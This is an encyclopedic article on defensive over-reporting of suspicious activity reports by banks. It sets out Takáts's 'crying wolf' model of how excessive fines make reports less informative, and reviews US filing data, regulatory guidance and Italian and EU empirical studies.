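# Defensive over-reporting of suspicious activity and Takáts's "crying wolf" theory

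## Suspicious activity reports and defensive filing

Banks and many other financial firms must tell the authorities when they suspect that a customer is moving criminal money. In the United States, they file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). This Treasury bureau is the country's financial intelligence unit, the government body that receives and analyses such reports. Other countries have similar units, and many call the form a suspicious transaction report.

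Defensive filing is reporting activity to protect the firm from punishment, whether or not the activity seems suspicious. American regulators have complained about it since at least 2004. In a 2007 working paper, the economist Előd Takáts developed a formal theory of the problem, which he called "crying wolf." He argued that if fines for failing to report are high enough, firms file so many reports that the reports become less informative. The theory applies to any law that punishes failure to report and tolerates false alarms, so it is relevant to penalties for AI companies that fail to report dangerous users.

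### Who must file, and on what suspicion

The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress amended in 1992 to include the reporting of suspicious transactions. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) applied the duty to banks from April of that year. According to FinCEN (2025), the duty now also covers casinos, money services businesses (such as firms that transmit money or cash cheques), securities and futures brokers, mutual funds, insurers, loan companies and the government-sponsored housing lenders. FinCEN has postponed the start date for investment advisers to January 2028.

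The federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) applies to transactions of at least $5,000. A bank must report a transaction when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is disguising its origin. It must also report a transaction that seems designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements. The broadest ground covers a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, if the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot yet name a suspect, and it may not tell the customer about the report.

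The report then enters a database that 464 agencies can search directly, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Those agencies ran 2.52 million searches in the year, and federal partners with their own connections ran another 61 million. FinCEN's staff also supplied about 540 analytical reports. Investigators often search the database after they have already opened a case. The IRS's criminal division searched it in 94% of its cases, while 11.7% of the investigations it opened that year began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing.

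Unlike a SAR, a currency transaction report requires no suspicion. A firm files one whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a business day. Firms filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025, more than four times the number of SARs. Because the threshold is fixed, customers can learn it and avoid a report by staying below it. Splitting up cash to do this, known as structuring, is a crime and one of the activities SARs are meant to catch.

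FinCEN's reporting rule describes kinds of suspicious transaction but does not specify how strong the suspicion must be. Several commenters on the 1995 draft objected to reporting transactions that they could not definitively link to wrongdoing. FinCEN answered that money laundering consists of "apparently lawful steps", such as opening accounts and wiring funds, which become criminal because of their purpose. Banks would have to judge each case on all its facts. The words "has reason to suspect" imposed a duty of diligence, so a bank could not excuse itself by failing to look. But the rule sets no probability threshold, so a compliance officer who thinks a transfer has a 5% chance of being criminal cannot tell from the rule whether that is enough to require a report.

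### The lopsided incentive

In a doubtful case, the officer can err by not reporting criminal activity (a missed report) or by reporting lawful activity (a needless report). The law treats these errors very differently.

The U.S. Code (2020) provides civil and criminal penalties for a missed report. FinCEN softened the threat a little in 1996. It wrote that failure to report "may" be a violation, instead of the draft's "shall", and said it would consider what the failure indicated about the bank's compliance systems. The penalties are still large. In 2004 one institution forfeited $40 million to federal prosecutors for unfiled and inaccurate SARs. FinCEN's civil penalties under the Act came to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and in August 2026 it fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million. Such penalties are commonly for weak compliance programmes as well as particular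 omissions.

There is no corresponding penalty for a needless report. The statute shields a firm and its staff from liability "to any person" for making a disclosure, and FinCEN confirmed in 1996 that the shield also covers voluntary reports. It does not protect a bank from prosecution for a crime to which the bank is itself a party. But Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, found that no institution has ever faced serious consequences for filing too much. Secrecy removes another possible check, because the customer, who has the most reason to object to a needless report, never hears of it.

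Filing takes staff time, which FinCEN originally estimated at one hour per report. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) proposed to count, for the first time, the work of reviewing alerts and documenting decisions not to file. A bank that has already investigated an alert therefore saves little by not filing. If the extra work of filing costs $100 and a missed report that later came to light would cost $1 million, the bank does better to file whenever the chance of that outcome exceeds one in 10,000, which is far below what most people would call suspicion.

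### What makes a filing defensive

William Fox, then FinCEN's director, told a seminar of bankers and lawyers that a defensive filing was a report on something that "really is not suspicious", and that banks often made such reports on the advice of lawyers or risk managers (*Remarks of William J. Fox*, 2004). By April 2005 he was putting more weight on motive. He wrote in *The SAR Activity Review* (2005), the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group's periodical for the industry, that firms were coming to see filing more reports as the key to avoiding scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Motive is the better test, because a firm can file purely to protect itself and happen to be right about the customer.

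Neither growth in the number of reports nor a high share of needless ones proves that banks are filing defensively. A wave of cheque fraud will raise the number even if every bank files in good faith. The legal standard is suspicion, and any standard short of proof produces needless reports. If a bank sincerely reports every transaction it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of being criminal, and its estimates are sound, nine in ten of its reports will concern lawful activity even though none are defensive.

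Whether over-reporting loses information depends on what the people reading the reports can do with them. Fox considered the objection that the government must be better off with more reports, and granted that for an investigator "the answer may be yes and may be no". Storage was cheap and software might sort the reports, but he worried that filings about unsuspicious activity would dilute the rest and leave innocent people's affairs in a government computer. Six months later he was more pessimistic about the software, because it is often impossible to tell that a report concerns nothing suspicious without the supporting documents, which stay at the bank.

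A report can be filed defensively and still be correct and informative. Suppose a customer receives five payments of $1,500 from strangers in a month and passes the money on, explaining that she is selling furniture for a relative. The bank's analyst more or less believes her and would let the matter drop, but files a report because an examiner might ask about it. Two years later, a detective searching for a fraud ring's accounts finds the report, and it connects two suspects whom nothing else had connected.

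FinCEN's reasoning in 1996 helps explain how this can happen: a skilful launderer spreads money over several institutions so that none of them sees the whole, and a fragment that looks weak to one bank may be the piece an investigator lacks. But if every bank reported every furniture seller, the detective's search would return hundreds of names, most of them useless, so the success of one such report is little evidence that banks should file all of them.

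### Growth in the number of reports

When FinCEN wrote the 1996 rule, it expected banks to file about 15,000 reports a year. By June 2004 firms had filed over 1.8 million in total, according to FinCEN's *By the Numbers*. BankersOnline's *FinCEN Addresses Two BSA Concerns* reported that Fox told Congress in May 2005 to expect more than 700,000 that year, a rise of over 37%. Filings reached 2.75 million in 2019 and a record 4.1 million in 2025. The 2025 total was 8% higher than in 2024, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a summary of FinCEN data by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million of the 2025 reports.

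FinCEN's annual review gives a higher figure, 4.8 million, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Most of the gap arises because the lower series counts only original reports, as Thomson Reuters explained of the same discrepancy in earlier years. It omits corrections and continuing reports, which a firm files when activity it has already reported goes on. Butler puts continuing reports at roughly 15% and corrections at another 5%. Adding 20% to 4.1 million gives 4.9 million, close to FinCEN's total for a slightly earlier twelve months.

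| Year | Original reports, calendar year | All reports, FinCEN's fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 4.3 million |
| 2023 | 3.81 million | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | 3.80 million | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | 4.11 million | 4.8 million |

Much of the long rise in SARs has causes other than fear of punishment. Money services businesses were required to file from 2002 and securities firms from 2003. By 2019 money services businesses, which the 1996 rule did not cover, were filing 32.9% of all SARs. Reports of fraud have also grown. Banks and credit unions reported cheque fraud more often than any other category from 2022 to 2024, and reports of cyber-related crime rose 30% in 2025. Some SARs, by design, do not reflect suspicion. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) notes that roughly 80% of SARs on marijuana businesses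 merely record that the customer is one.

Automation and the concentration of filing among a few institutions make the total number of SARs even harder to interpret. In FinCEN's data for 2019, about 85% of SARs arrived in electronic batches, which large firms with automated systems generally use. Ten filers produced nearly half of all reports, and fewer than 2% of filers produced 81%. More than half of the 12,148 institutions that filed any SARs filed fewer than ten. New detection software at one very large bank could therefore affect the national count more than changed attitudes toward filing at thousands of small banks, so the count alone is a poor measure of defensive filing.

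### How regulators have answered

Fox blamed the government for part of the problem. Prosecutors had begun to treat compliance failures as crimes, and he heard "too many stories" of examiners judging a bank by how many SARs its peers had filed. In remarks published in American Banker's *No Clear Answer to Problem of Defensive SARs*, he told bankers that defensive filing was "as big a failure as not filing in many respects". The 2005 warning acknowledged that volume alone might not reveal a problem. It called for a single clear policy that all examiners would apply consistently, but proposed no fee or penalty for needless reports.

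In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued guidance intended to make it easier for firms not to file. Cash transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not require a SAR unless the firm has some reason to suspect evasion. A firm that has filed on a customer need not run a separate review to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested repeat reports every 90 days in 2000, and the industry came to treat them as an obligation. A firm also need not record why it decided not to file, and if it chooses to, a short statement will usually do.

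This last answer matters most to an officer with a doubtful case, who had sometimes found a report the easier document to defend. But the guidance did not change any legal requirements or penalties. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo whom Butler interviewed, expects the relief on repeat reviews to leave the published totals unchanged, because those totals never included continuing reports.

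A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April addresses penalties more directly. Once a bank has properly established its compliance programme, regulators could bring certain enforcement actions only for the most serious deficiencies in how the bank runs it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July, aimed at "significant or systemic" failures. Both were still proposals when the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reviewed them in late October. If adopted, they should reduce a bank's fear that one overlooked transaction will bring a sanction, but the bank would still lose only staff time by filing a needless report.

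Automated drafting could make filing even easier. In December 2025 Australia's financial intelligence unit, AUSTRAC, warned banks about reports written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, did not want a flood of "low-quality" reports with a lot of data but little intelligence, and suggested that some banks might be sending large volumes simply to avoid penalties. AUSTRAC officials reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Butler expects a similar surge in the United States over the next two to four years, as small teams that now handle a few cases a week begin handling dozens.

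AUSTRAC has also found under-reporting. When it examined the wealth management sector, it found that 98% of firms had not filed any reports in 2025, and that three businesses accounted for nearly two-thirds of the sector's filings. In an earlier compliance survey, 92% of these firms had claimed to have no high-risk customers. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, took the figures as a sign that many firms lacked the systems to detect suspicious activity, and reminded them that they did not need proof of an offence to report.

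## Takáts's model of fines and reporting

A bank loses far more by missing a report than by filing a needless one, so it might file too often. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) examined how large a fine would have to be to cause this, and why the extra reports would do harm instead of merely wasting effort. He presented the paper as the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement. He thought the same problem arose when auditors flag too many transactions as important or manufacturers warn of every conceivable hazard, because this also makes the important information harder to find.

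The International Monetary Fund issued the paper in 2007 (Takáts 2007), and *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* published it in 2011 (Takáts 2011). Both abstracts give the same argument and remedies, and the later one adds that "more reports can mean less information".

### Assumptions and order of moves

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is either laundering or legal. Takáts makes five main assumptions. First, communication is coarse, meaning that the bank can choose whether to file a report but cannot convey everything it knows in a short form. Second, the government fines the bank only for missed reports. Third, the bank is never certain, so any transaction might be laundering. Fourth, the bank has to both monitor and report, and it cannot report a transaction it has not monitored because a SAR requires details. Fifth, nobody can verify afterwards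 what the bank knew, because nobody can reproduce the local information behind its judgement.

The government sets the fine in advance. The bank decides whether to monitor the transaction, and if it does, it receives a high or low signal of how suspicious the transaction is. It then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays the fine. Both sides are risk neutral, so they care only about average gains and losses.

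| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Base rate: the chance that the transaction is laundering | 0.1 |
| δ | Signal precision: the chance that the bank's signal is right | 0.9 |
| m | Cost of monitoring | 1 |
| c | Cost of filing a report | 1 |
| ρh | Social benefit of prosecuting laundering: its harm, h, times the share that prosecution makes good, ρ | 160 |
| k | Cost of investigation: effort I costs kI² | 100 |
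| p₁ | Chance of a high signal | 0.18 |
| β₁, β₀ | Chance of laundering after a high signal and after a low one | 0.5, 0.0122 |
| I₁, I₀ | Investigation effort with a report and without one, measured as the chance of uncovering the truth | 0.4, 0.0098 |
| F | Fine for a missed report | varies |

The example's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from banking data. Suppose there are 1,000 transactions of this kind, of which 100 are laundering. The signal is wrong a tenth of the time, so 90 of the laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 legal ones give a high signal. Half of the 180 high signals therefore come from laundering, compared with only 10 of the 820 low signals. In symbols, p₁ = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ), β₁ = αδ/p₁ and β₀ = α(1 − δ)/(1 − p₁).

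If a transaction has probability β of being money laundering, investigating it with effort I brings an expected benefit of βIρh at a cost of kI². The benefit minus the cost is greatest when I = βρh/(2k). If the bank reports only high signals, the government therefore sets I₁ at 0.4 and I₀ at about 0.0098.

### The two limits on the fine

The bank can ignore the transaction, report it only if the signal is high, or report it whatever the signal. Each choice has an expected cost.

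| What the bank does | Expected cost to the bank |
|---|---|
| Does not monitor | αI₀F |
| Monitors and reports only high signals | m + p₁c + α(1 − δ)I₀F |
| Monitors and reports everything | m + c |

A bank that does not monitor risks a fine on every laundering transaction. If it reports selectively, it risks fines only on laundering that gave a low signal. If it reports every transaction, it avoids fines but must pay the cost of reporting each one.

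Selective reporting costs no more than ignoring the transaction when m + p₁c + α(1 − δ)I₀F ≤ αI₀F. Collecting the terms in F gives the lower limit:

F ≥ F* = (p₁c + m)/(αδI₀) ≈ 1,344

The upper limit comes from comparing selective reporting with reporting everything. The two differ only when the signal is low. The bank will leave such a transaction unreported if the expected fine, β₀I₀F, is no more than the cost of a report, c. Hence:

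F ≤ F** = c/(β₀I₀) ≈ 8,405

With a fine of 5,000, the bank's average cost is 4.88 if it ignores the transaction, 1.67 if it reports selectively and 2 if it reports everything, so it reports selectively. With a fine of 10,000, selective reporting costs 2.16, so the bank does better to report everything, even transactions that it thinks have a 1.2% chance of being laundering.

The bank responds to its expected penalty for leaving a laundering transaction unreported, I₀F, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. In the example, this must lie between about 13 and 82. The same fine can therefore become excessive if the government investigates unreported transactions more vigorously.

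### The three outcomes

When fines are very low, the bank does not monitor or report. The government then knows only the base rate and investigates every transaction with the same effort, αρh/2k, which is 0.08, so it prosecutes 8% of laundering. The bank has no reason to start monitoring and reporting until the fine reaches a lower threshold, F′, which is (p₁c + m)/(αδ × 0.08), or about 164.

Within the workable range, from F* to F**, the bank reports only high signals. The government uncovers 40% of the laundering that the bank reports and about 1% of the rest, so it prosecutes 36% overall. Above F**, the bank reports everything. The government then learns nothing from a report, and the share prosecuted falls back to 8%.

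For fines between 164 and 1,344, neither ignoring transactions nor reporting selectively is stable. If the bank ignores transactions, the government investigates unreported ones with effort 0.08, which makes the expected fine large enough to justify monitoring. If the bank reports selectively, that effort drops to 0.0098 and the expected fine becomes too small to justify monitoring. When a fine allows several outcomes, Takáts assumes that the government can bring about the best one.

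Takáts calls the resulting relationship the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. As the fine increases, prosecutions rise and then return to their original level, while the number of reports only grows. In the example, the bank reports no transactions at first, then 18%, and finally all of them.

The government in the model reads every report, so the loss of information does not come from overwork. Its average effort is also the same in all three outcomes, at 0.08 per transaction. When the bank reports selectively, the government has a reason to concentrate that effort on a group of transactions, half of which are criminal. If investigators also had too little time to read every report, over-reporting would do more damage than the model predicts.

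Reporting everything is also worse than reporting nothing, because the bank spends 2 on monitoring and filing to no effect. After subtracting the bank's and the government's costs, society gains 1.71 per transaction when the bank reports selectively and 0.64 when it does nothing. Society loses 1.36 when the bank reports everything, so it would be better off with no enforcement. Takáts concludes that a government unsure where the workable range lies should err towards lower fines.

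The 2006 text contains some algebra errors. Its condition for monitoring to be socially worthwhile multiplies c by the probability of a low signal (0.82) instead of the probability of a report (0.18), though the example satisfies both versions. Its formula for F′ omits a factor of α and so would give about 16 instead of 164. These errors do not affect F*, F** or the three outcomes.

### How the workable range moves

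Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive the range is.

| Change to the example | F* | F** | Laundering prosecuted within the range | Laundering prosecuted if the bank reports everything or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,344 | 8,405 | 36% | 8% |
| Harm doubles (ρh = 320) | 672 | 4,203 | 72% | 16% |
| Base rate doubles (α = 0.2) | 324 | 1,711 | 50% | 16% |
| Signal is more precise (δ = 0.95) | 2,580 | 36,980 | 52% | 8% |
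| A report costs 0.1 | 1,159 | 841 | No fine works | 8% |

The most surprising result is that a fine can become excessive when laundering does more harm. A government that learns that laundering is more damaging than it thought will investigate harder, which raises the bank's expected penalty even if the fine stays the same. The government may want to raise the fine too, but the existing one may already be too high. For example, a fine of 5,000 is comfortably within the original range, but if harm doubles, it becomes excessive, and the share of laundering prosecuted falls from 36% to 16% despite the government's greater effort. Takáts therefore suggested that the heavier fines under the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, may have been "intuitive, but mistaken".

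A higher base rate also calls for lower fines, partly because more of the transactions with low signals involve laundering. Costlier investigation calls for higher fines, because the government investigates less and each fine must be larger to have the same effect. More expensive monitoring raises F* but does not change F**, because a bank that reports everything has to monitor anyway.

The 2006 text incorrectly states that F* falls as the signal becomes more precise. The formula for F* shows that it rises, as the table illustrates. When the bank is good at spotting laundering, few unreported transactions are criminal, so the government seldom investigates them, and a larger fine is needed to keep the bank monitoring. F** rises much faster than F*, however, so better detection widens the range between the two.

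The range disappears if filing a report costs too little relative to monitoring. F* is no higher than F** only if m ≤ (1 − α)(2δ − 1)c/(1 − δ), which in the example means that monitoring must cost no more than 7.2 times as much as filing. When a report costs 0.1, monitoring costs ten times as much, so any fine large enough to make the bank monitor its transactions also makes it report all of them. Changing the investigation effort does not help, because it moves F* and F** in the same proportion.

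### Remedies

Takáts proposed lowering fines into the workable range and saw signs that the United States was already doing so. The Justice Department had centralised decisions to prosecute banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, after a case against AmSouth Bank in Mississippi left banks afraid of being punished by too many authorities. One banking regulator had also circulated a memorandum to say that it had no zero-tolerance policy.

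A reporting fee deals with the case in which no fine works. Each report makes the others less informative, and a fee charges the bank that files it for this harm, which the bank would not otherwise bear. When a report costs 0.1, a fee of about 0.04 is just enough to bring F* and F** together. That leaves almost no margin for error, whereas a fee of 0.9 would restore the original range of 1,344 to 8,405. Takáts noted that new technology was likely to make reporting cheaper and might call for higher fees. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive.

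When Takáts extended the model to let signals and monitoring effort vary continuously, he found that fees are generally necessary for the best outcome. A single fine usually cannot set both how carefully the bank monitors and how suspicious it must be before it reports.

But a fee applies to useful reports as well as needless ones, and the wrong fee can cause under-reporting. If the fine is 1,344, the lowest that works in the original example, a fee of 0.5 raises F* to about 1,446, and the bank stops monitoring. So a government that introduces a fee may have to raise its fines, even though lowering them is the first remedy on the list.

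He also proposed a safe harbour, under which supervisors would guarantee that banks with good reporting paid no fines for some period. The proposal fits poorly with his assumptions. A bank certain of paying no fine has no reason to monitor, and if nobody can verify its signals, supervisors will struggle to judge whether it reports well.

The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 avoids part of this difficulty. A bank could still face action for serious failures in running its compliance programme, so it would have an incentive to keep monitoring to a tolerable standard. A complete exemption from fines would remove that incentive.

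### The case for maximal fines

The case for lower fines conflicts with a well-known argument by the economist Becker (1968). Catching offenders takes police and court time, whereas a fine only transfers money and costs society almost nothing. If offenders are risk neutral, the government can therefore cut the probability of conviction almost to zero and raise the punishment enough to keep the expected penalty unchanged. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that the optimal fine for a risk-neutral offender is the offender's entire wealth.

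Takáts argues that banks "are not criminals, but rather honest informants". A stronger incentive deters offenders from crime, but it distorts the information banks provide, because a bank that becomes too cautious stops distinguishing between strong and weak suspicions.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the bank, like the offender, responds to the expected penalty. A fine of 100,000 would be workable in the example if the government investigated unreported transactions with effort 0.0005, for an expected penalty of 50. The government would lose very little, since investigations of unreported transactions uncover only about 0.1% of all laundering. Takáts's case against very large fines therefore depends on his assumption that the government always investigates as hard as is worthwhile, which rules out such low effort. The assumption seems realistic, because few governments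 could credibly promise to ignore leads about laundering that banks had missed.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption of coarse communication looks weakest, because a real SAR includes a written narrative. Examiners following the procedures of the FFIEC, the joint council of American bank regulators, check that narratives are complete and "clearly explain why the activity is suspicious". If a narrative reliably revealed whether the bank's signal was high or low, the government could sort the reports itself, and reporting everything would waste money without obscuring the high-signal reports.

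In the model, the bank could be honest without risking a fine, since filing protects it whatever the report says. In practice, a bank that files to protect itself may be reluctant to write that it saw nothing suspicious, and the examiners' standard encourages it to make a weak case sound strong. Narratives probably preserve some of the information that the model treats as lost, but they are least reliable when a bank files to protect itself.

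*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) proposes a system in which firms' reports yield a probability for each transaction, not just a yes or no. Firms earn credit under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them the best average score when they state their true estimate. One such rule deducts the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting laundering as 1 and a legal transaction as 0. A firm that believes the probability is 10% loses 0.09 on average if it reports 10%, but 0.25 if it reports 50%.

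Their concern is under-reporting, because firms share the benefits of detection while each bears its own compliance costs. In their simulations, requiring firms to share information raised welfare only from 54% to 56% of the maximum possible. Adding a rule that scores firms' reports raised it to 87%. The scheme can score a report only if authorities eventually establish whether the transaction was criminal.

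Investigators may also be able to search and rank reports. In the model, a report is only a flag, and the government knows nothing else about the transaction. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) describes intelligence units that automatically receive records of large cash transactions and all international transfers, and use suspicion reports to mark a small set of people and firms as risky. Machine learning could help them analyse this material. The government could then still aim its investigations if banks reported everything, and the share of laundering prosecuted would not fall as low as 8%. But the same paper emphasises that transaction data alone cannot identify financial crime with certainty. This supports the assumption that banks are always uncertain, and suggests that software cannot fully replace the judgement of someone who knows the customer.

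Not every bank reports honestly. *Corruption and Money Laundering* points out that organised crime may corrupt financial institutions, and Takáts thought that individually owned money-transmitting businesses might have stronger reasons than bank managers to ignore laundering. Suppose a bank loses business worth 5 each time it reports a customer. Its effective cost of reporting rises from 1 to 6, and its workable range of fines moves to about 2,369–50,430. A fine of 2,000, which suits an honest bank, would be too small for this one.

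Becker's reasoning applies again to a bank that knowingly takes part in laundering. One alternative is to get the information from whistleblowers, which would not depend on banks' cooperation. FREE Policy Briefs' *Sanctions Enforcement and Money Laundering* proposes rewarding them.

The record of American penalties supports the assumption that fines follow missed reports. Takáts acknowledged in a footnote that regulators formally punish banks for weak procedures, but he argued that the effect is much the same, because regulators test those procedures by checking whether the bank reported the transactions that later looked suspicious.

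The examiners' manual partly supports Takáts. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and directs examiners to focus on policies and processes. It also directs them to review individual filing decisions to check whether those processes work.

Monitoring is easier to inspect than suspicion. An examiner can check whether a bank has working software and enough trained staff, even if nobody can reconstruct how a particular transfer looked at the time. If supervisors could guarantee monitoring this way, the fine would only need to make the bank report high signals, and its lower limit would fall from 1,344 to c/(β₁I₀), or about 205. Because β₁ is always greater than β₀, some range of fines would always work, even if reports cost the bank very little, and no fee would be necessary.

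If examiners could also verify the signal itself, they could penalise only banks that had ignored strong grounds for suspicion. A bank with a low signal would then not risk a penalty for failing to report. Hindsight makes this difficult, because an ordinary payment can look like an obvious warning once the customer turns out to be a criminal. Written records made at the time would help, but under the October 2025 guidance banks no longer have to document decisions not to file, so examiners have less evidence of what the bank knew.

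## Evidence on whether more reports have meant less information

Takáts compared his model with American figures on fines, reports and prosecutions. The model predicts that if fines become excessive, reports will increase while prosecutions fall, and he found roughly this pattern.

### Takáts's American figures

FinCEN first fined firms for neglecting SARs in 2002. Its fines totalled $0.1 million that year, $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by an average of 20,381 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by 44,531 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet federal prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts cited estimates that laundering had stayed at around 8% of GDP, so a fall in laundering did not seem to explain the decline.

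Prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN's first fine, which fits the theory poorly. A broader measure, fines and restitution, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, but it includes penalties on individuals and covers years in which prosecutions were still rising. The model allows for that rise because it predicts that prosecutions first increase with fines and later fall, but almost any peak in prosecutions would fit this prediction.

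National totals also cannot separate the effect of fines from the effects of other changes. If agents moved from drug money to terrorism after September 2001, they would have brought fewer laundering cases even if banks' reports were as informative as before. Charging launderers with the underlying fraud instead of laundering would also have lowered the count. Takáts called the evidence "scattered" and offered his policy proposals as suggestions for debate.

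Comparing many countries avoids some of these problems. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, matched reports filed in European Union countries from 2006 to 2014 with later convictions. In their simplest comparison, a country with twice as many reports per head had almost 40% more convictions the next year. But when they compared each country with its own past and allowed for the general upward trend, the relationship disappeared. They concluded that more reports do not necessarily lead to more convictions.

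This undermines the use of report counts as a measure of success, but it only weakly supports Takáts's theory, which predicts that excessive reporting reduces convictions. The data may also be too poor to reveal a real effect. Countries define reports differently, and Jensen and colleagues had conviction figures for only 179 of a possible 308 country-years.

### What crying wolf would look like in the data

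If a bank reports its most suspicious cases first, each further batch is weaker. The average report therefore becomes less useful as the number grows, even if the extra reports help investigators. Crying wolf occurs only if the extra reports reduce what investigators achieve overall. The earlier numerical example, with 1,000 transactions of which 100 are laundering, shows the difference.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Reports about laundering | Share about laundering | Laundering transactions prosecuted |
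|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 8 |
| High signals only | 180 | 90 | 50% | 36 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8 |

When the bank goes from reporting only high signals to reporting everything, it reports slightly more laundering, but the government prosecutes much less of it. The number of good reports can therefore rise even if the theory is right. A fall in their share is not proof of the theory, because a bank that had reported only its ten most blatant cases would lower that share by reporting all 180 high signals, while giving the government more information. A useful study has to measure the mix of reports and, ideally, what investigators did with them.

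No real banking system reports every transaction. Italian banks filed 112,674 reports in 2012 and 2013, or about one for every 5,200 transactions of €15,000 or more. The practical question is whether pressure from the authorities makes banks add weak reports to the ones they already file.

### Italian banks after an inspection

The best evidence on this comes from *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which covers 736 Italian banks. The Bank of Italy or the country's financial intelligence unit inspected 325 of them in 2012 or 2013. In 192 cases the authorities then took action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. In Takáts's terms, an inspection raises the expected penalty for a missed report.

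Gara and colleagues compared the change in each inspected bank's reporting, from the quarters before its inspection to the quarters after, with the change at uninspected banks over the same period. They gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting. They measured quality by the intelligence unit's risk rating of each report, which runs from 0 to 5 and combines an algorithm with an analyst's judgement. They counted ratings of 3 or more as high.

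After an inspection, banks filed about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an 18% increase on the average of 20. High-rated reports rose by 1.7 and low-rated ones by 1.6. Half of all reports in the sample had high ratings, so the share of high-rated reports barely changed.

Gara and colleagues estimated that the high-rated share of reports rose by 3 percentage points. If all the extra reports had been low-rated, the share would have fallen from 50% to about 42%. The estimate is too imprecise to show that quality improved, but by a rough calculation its margin of error allows for a fall of at most slightly more than 2 points. The increase in reporting came mainly from banks that the authorities had reprimanded or sanctioned, while inspections that led to no action had little effect.

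After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they themselves rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggested that the banks might have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or might have wanted to look more diligent. The intelligence unit's ratings did not shift in the same way, which supports the worry that a bank under pressure will overstate weak cases.

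The journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), added data on what investigators did with the reports. Reports that were relevant to investigations also increased. There was some evidence that banks had become better at screening as well as working harder, so an inspection may have taught them how to screen in addition to frightening them.

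These results are limited because the authorities did not choose banks to inspect at random, and because all four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or the intelligence unit, whose inspections they were evaluating. The unadjusted figures are also less favourable, with the high-rated share of all reports from inspected banks falling from about 55% before inspection to 47% afterwards. The researchers used matched comparisons because a few very large banks account for much of those totals and the post-inspection reports come from a later period.

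The median bank in the sample filed only two reports a quarter, so many of these banks could probably have reported more without making their best cases harder to find. The study is good evidence that pressure on such banks does not necessarily make their reports less informative, but it is much weaker evidence about an American bank that already files thousands of reports.

### The claim that Italian bankers cried wolf

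In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy from 2009 to 2012. The country had just replaced standard criteria with a system that asked banks to judge risk for themselves, and the researchers examined whether banks had responded by requiring less evidence before reporting.

Nobody can observe this threshold directly. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues estimated it for Italian provinces by comparing the number of reports with the number of crimes that produce dirty money, such as fraud and drug trafficking. They took more reports per crime to mean a lower threshold. The threshold fell every year by this measure, and they inferred that needless reports had increased and missed reports had decreased. They concluded that Italian bankers were "likely to 'cry wolf'".

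They also looked at how often the intelligence unit dismissed the laundering reports it analysed. The dismissal rate rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011, although banks kept filing more reports. They attributed the later fall to a new computer system at the unit. If they are right, the dismissal rate depends on how the unit works as well as on the quality of reports, so the 2009 jump could also have come from the unit.

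The statistical case is weaker still. The estimated threshold is calculated from the number of reports, so it will tend to fall whenever reports rise, whatever the banks' standards. A second test compares the threshold with the rate of money laundering. The paper's text describes the association as negative, which would fit the conclusion, but the published table shows a positive one. Under the rules Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues set out beforehand, a positive association would mean that banks were demanding more evidence than would best deter laundering. Unless the sign in the table is a misprint, this test contradicts their conclusion.

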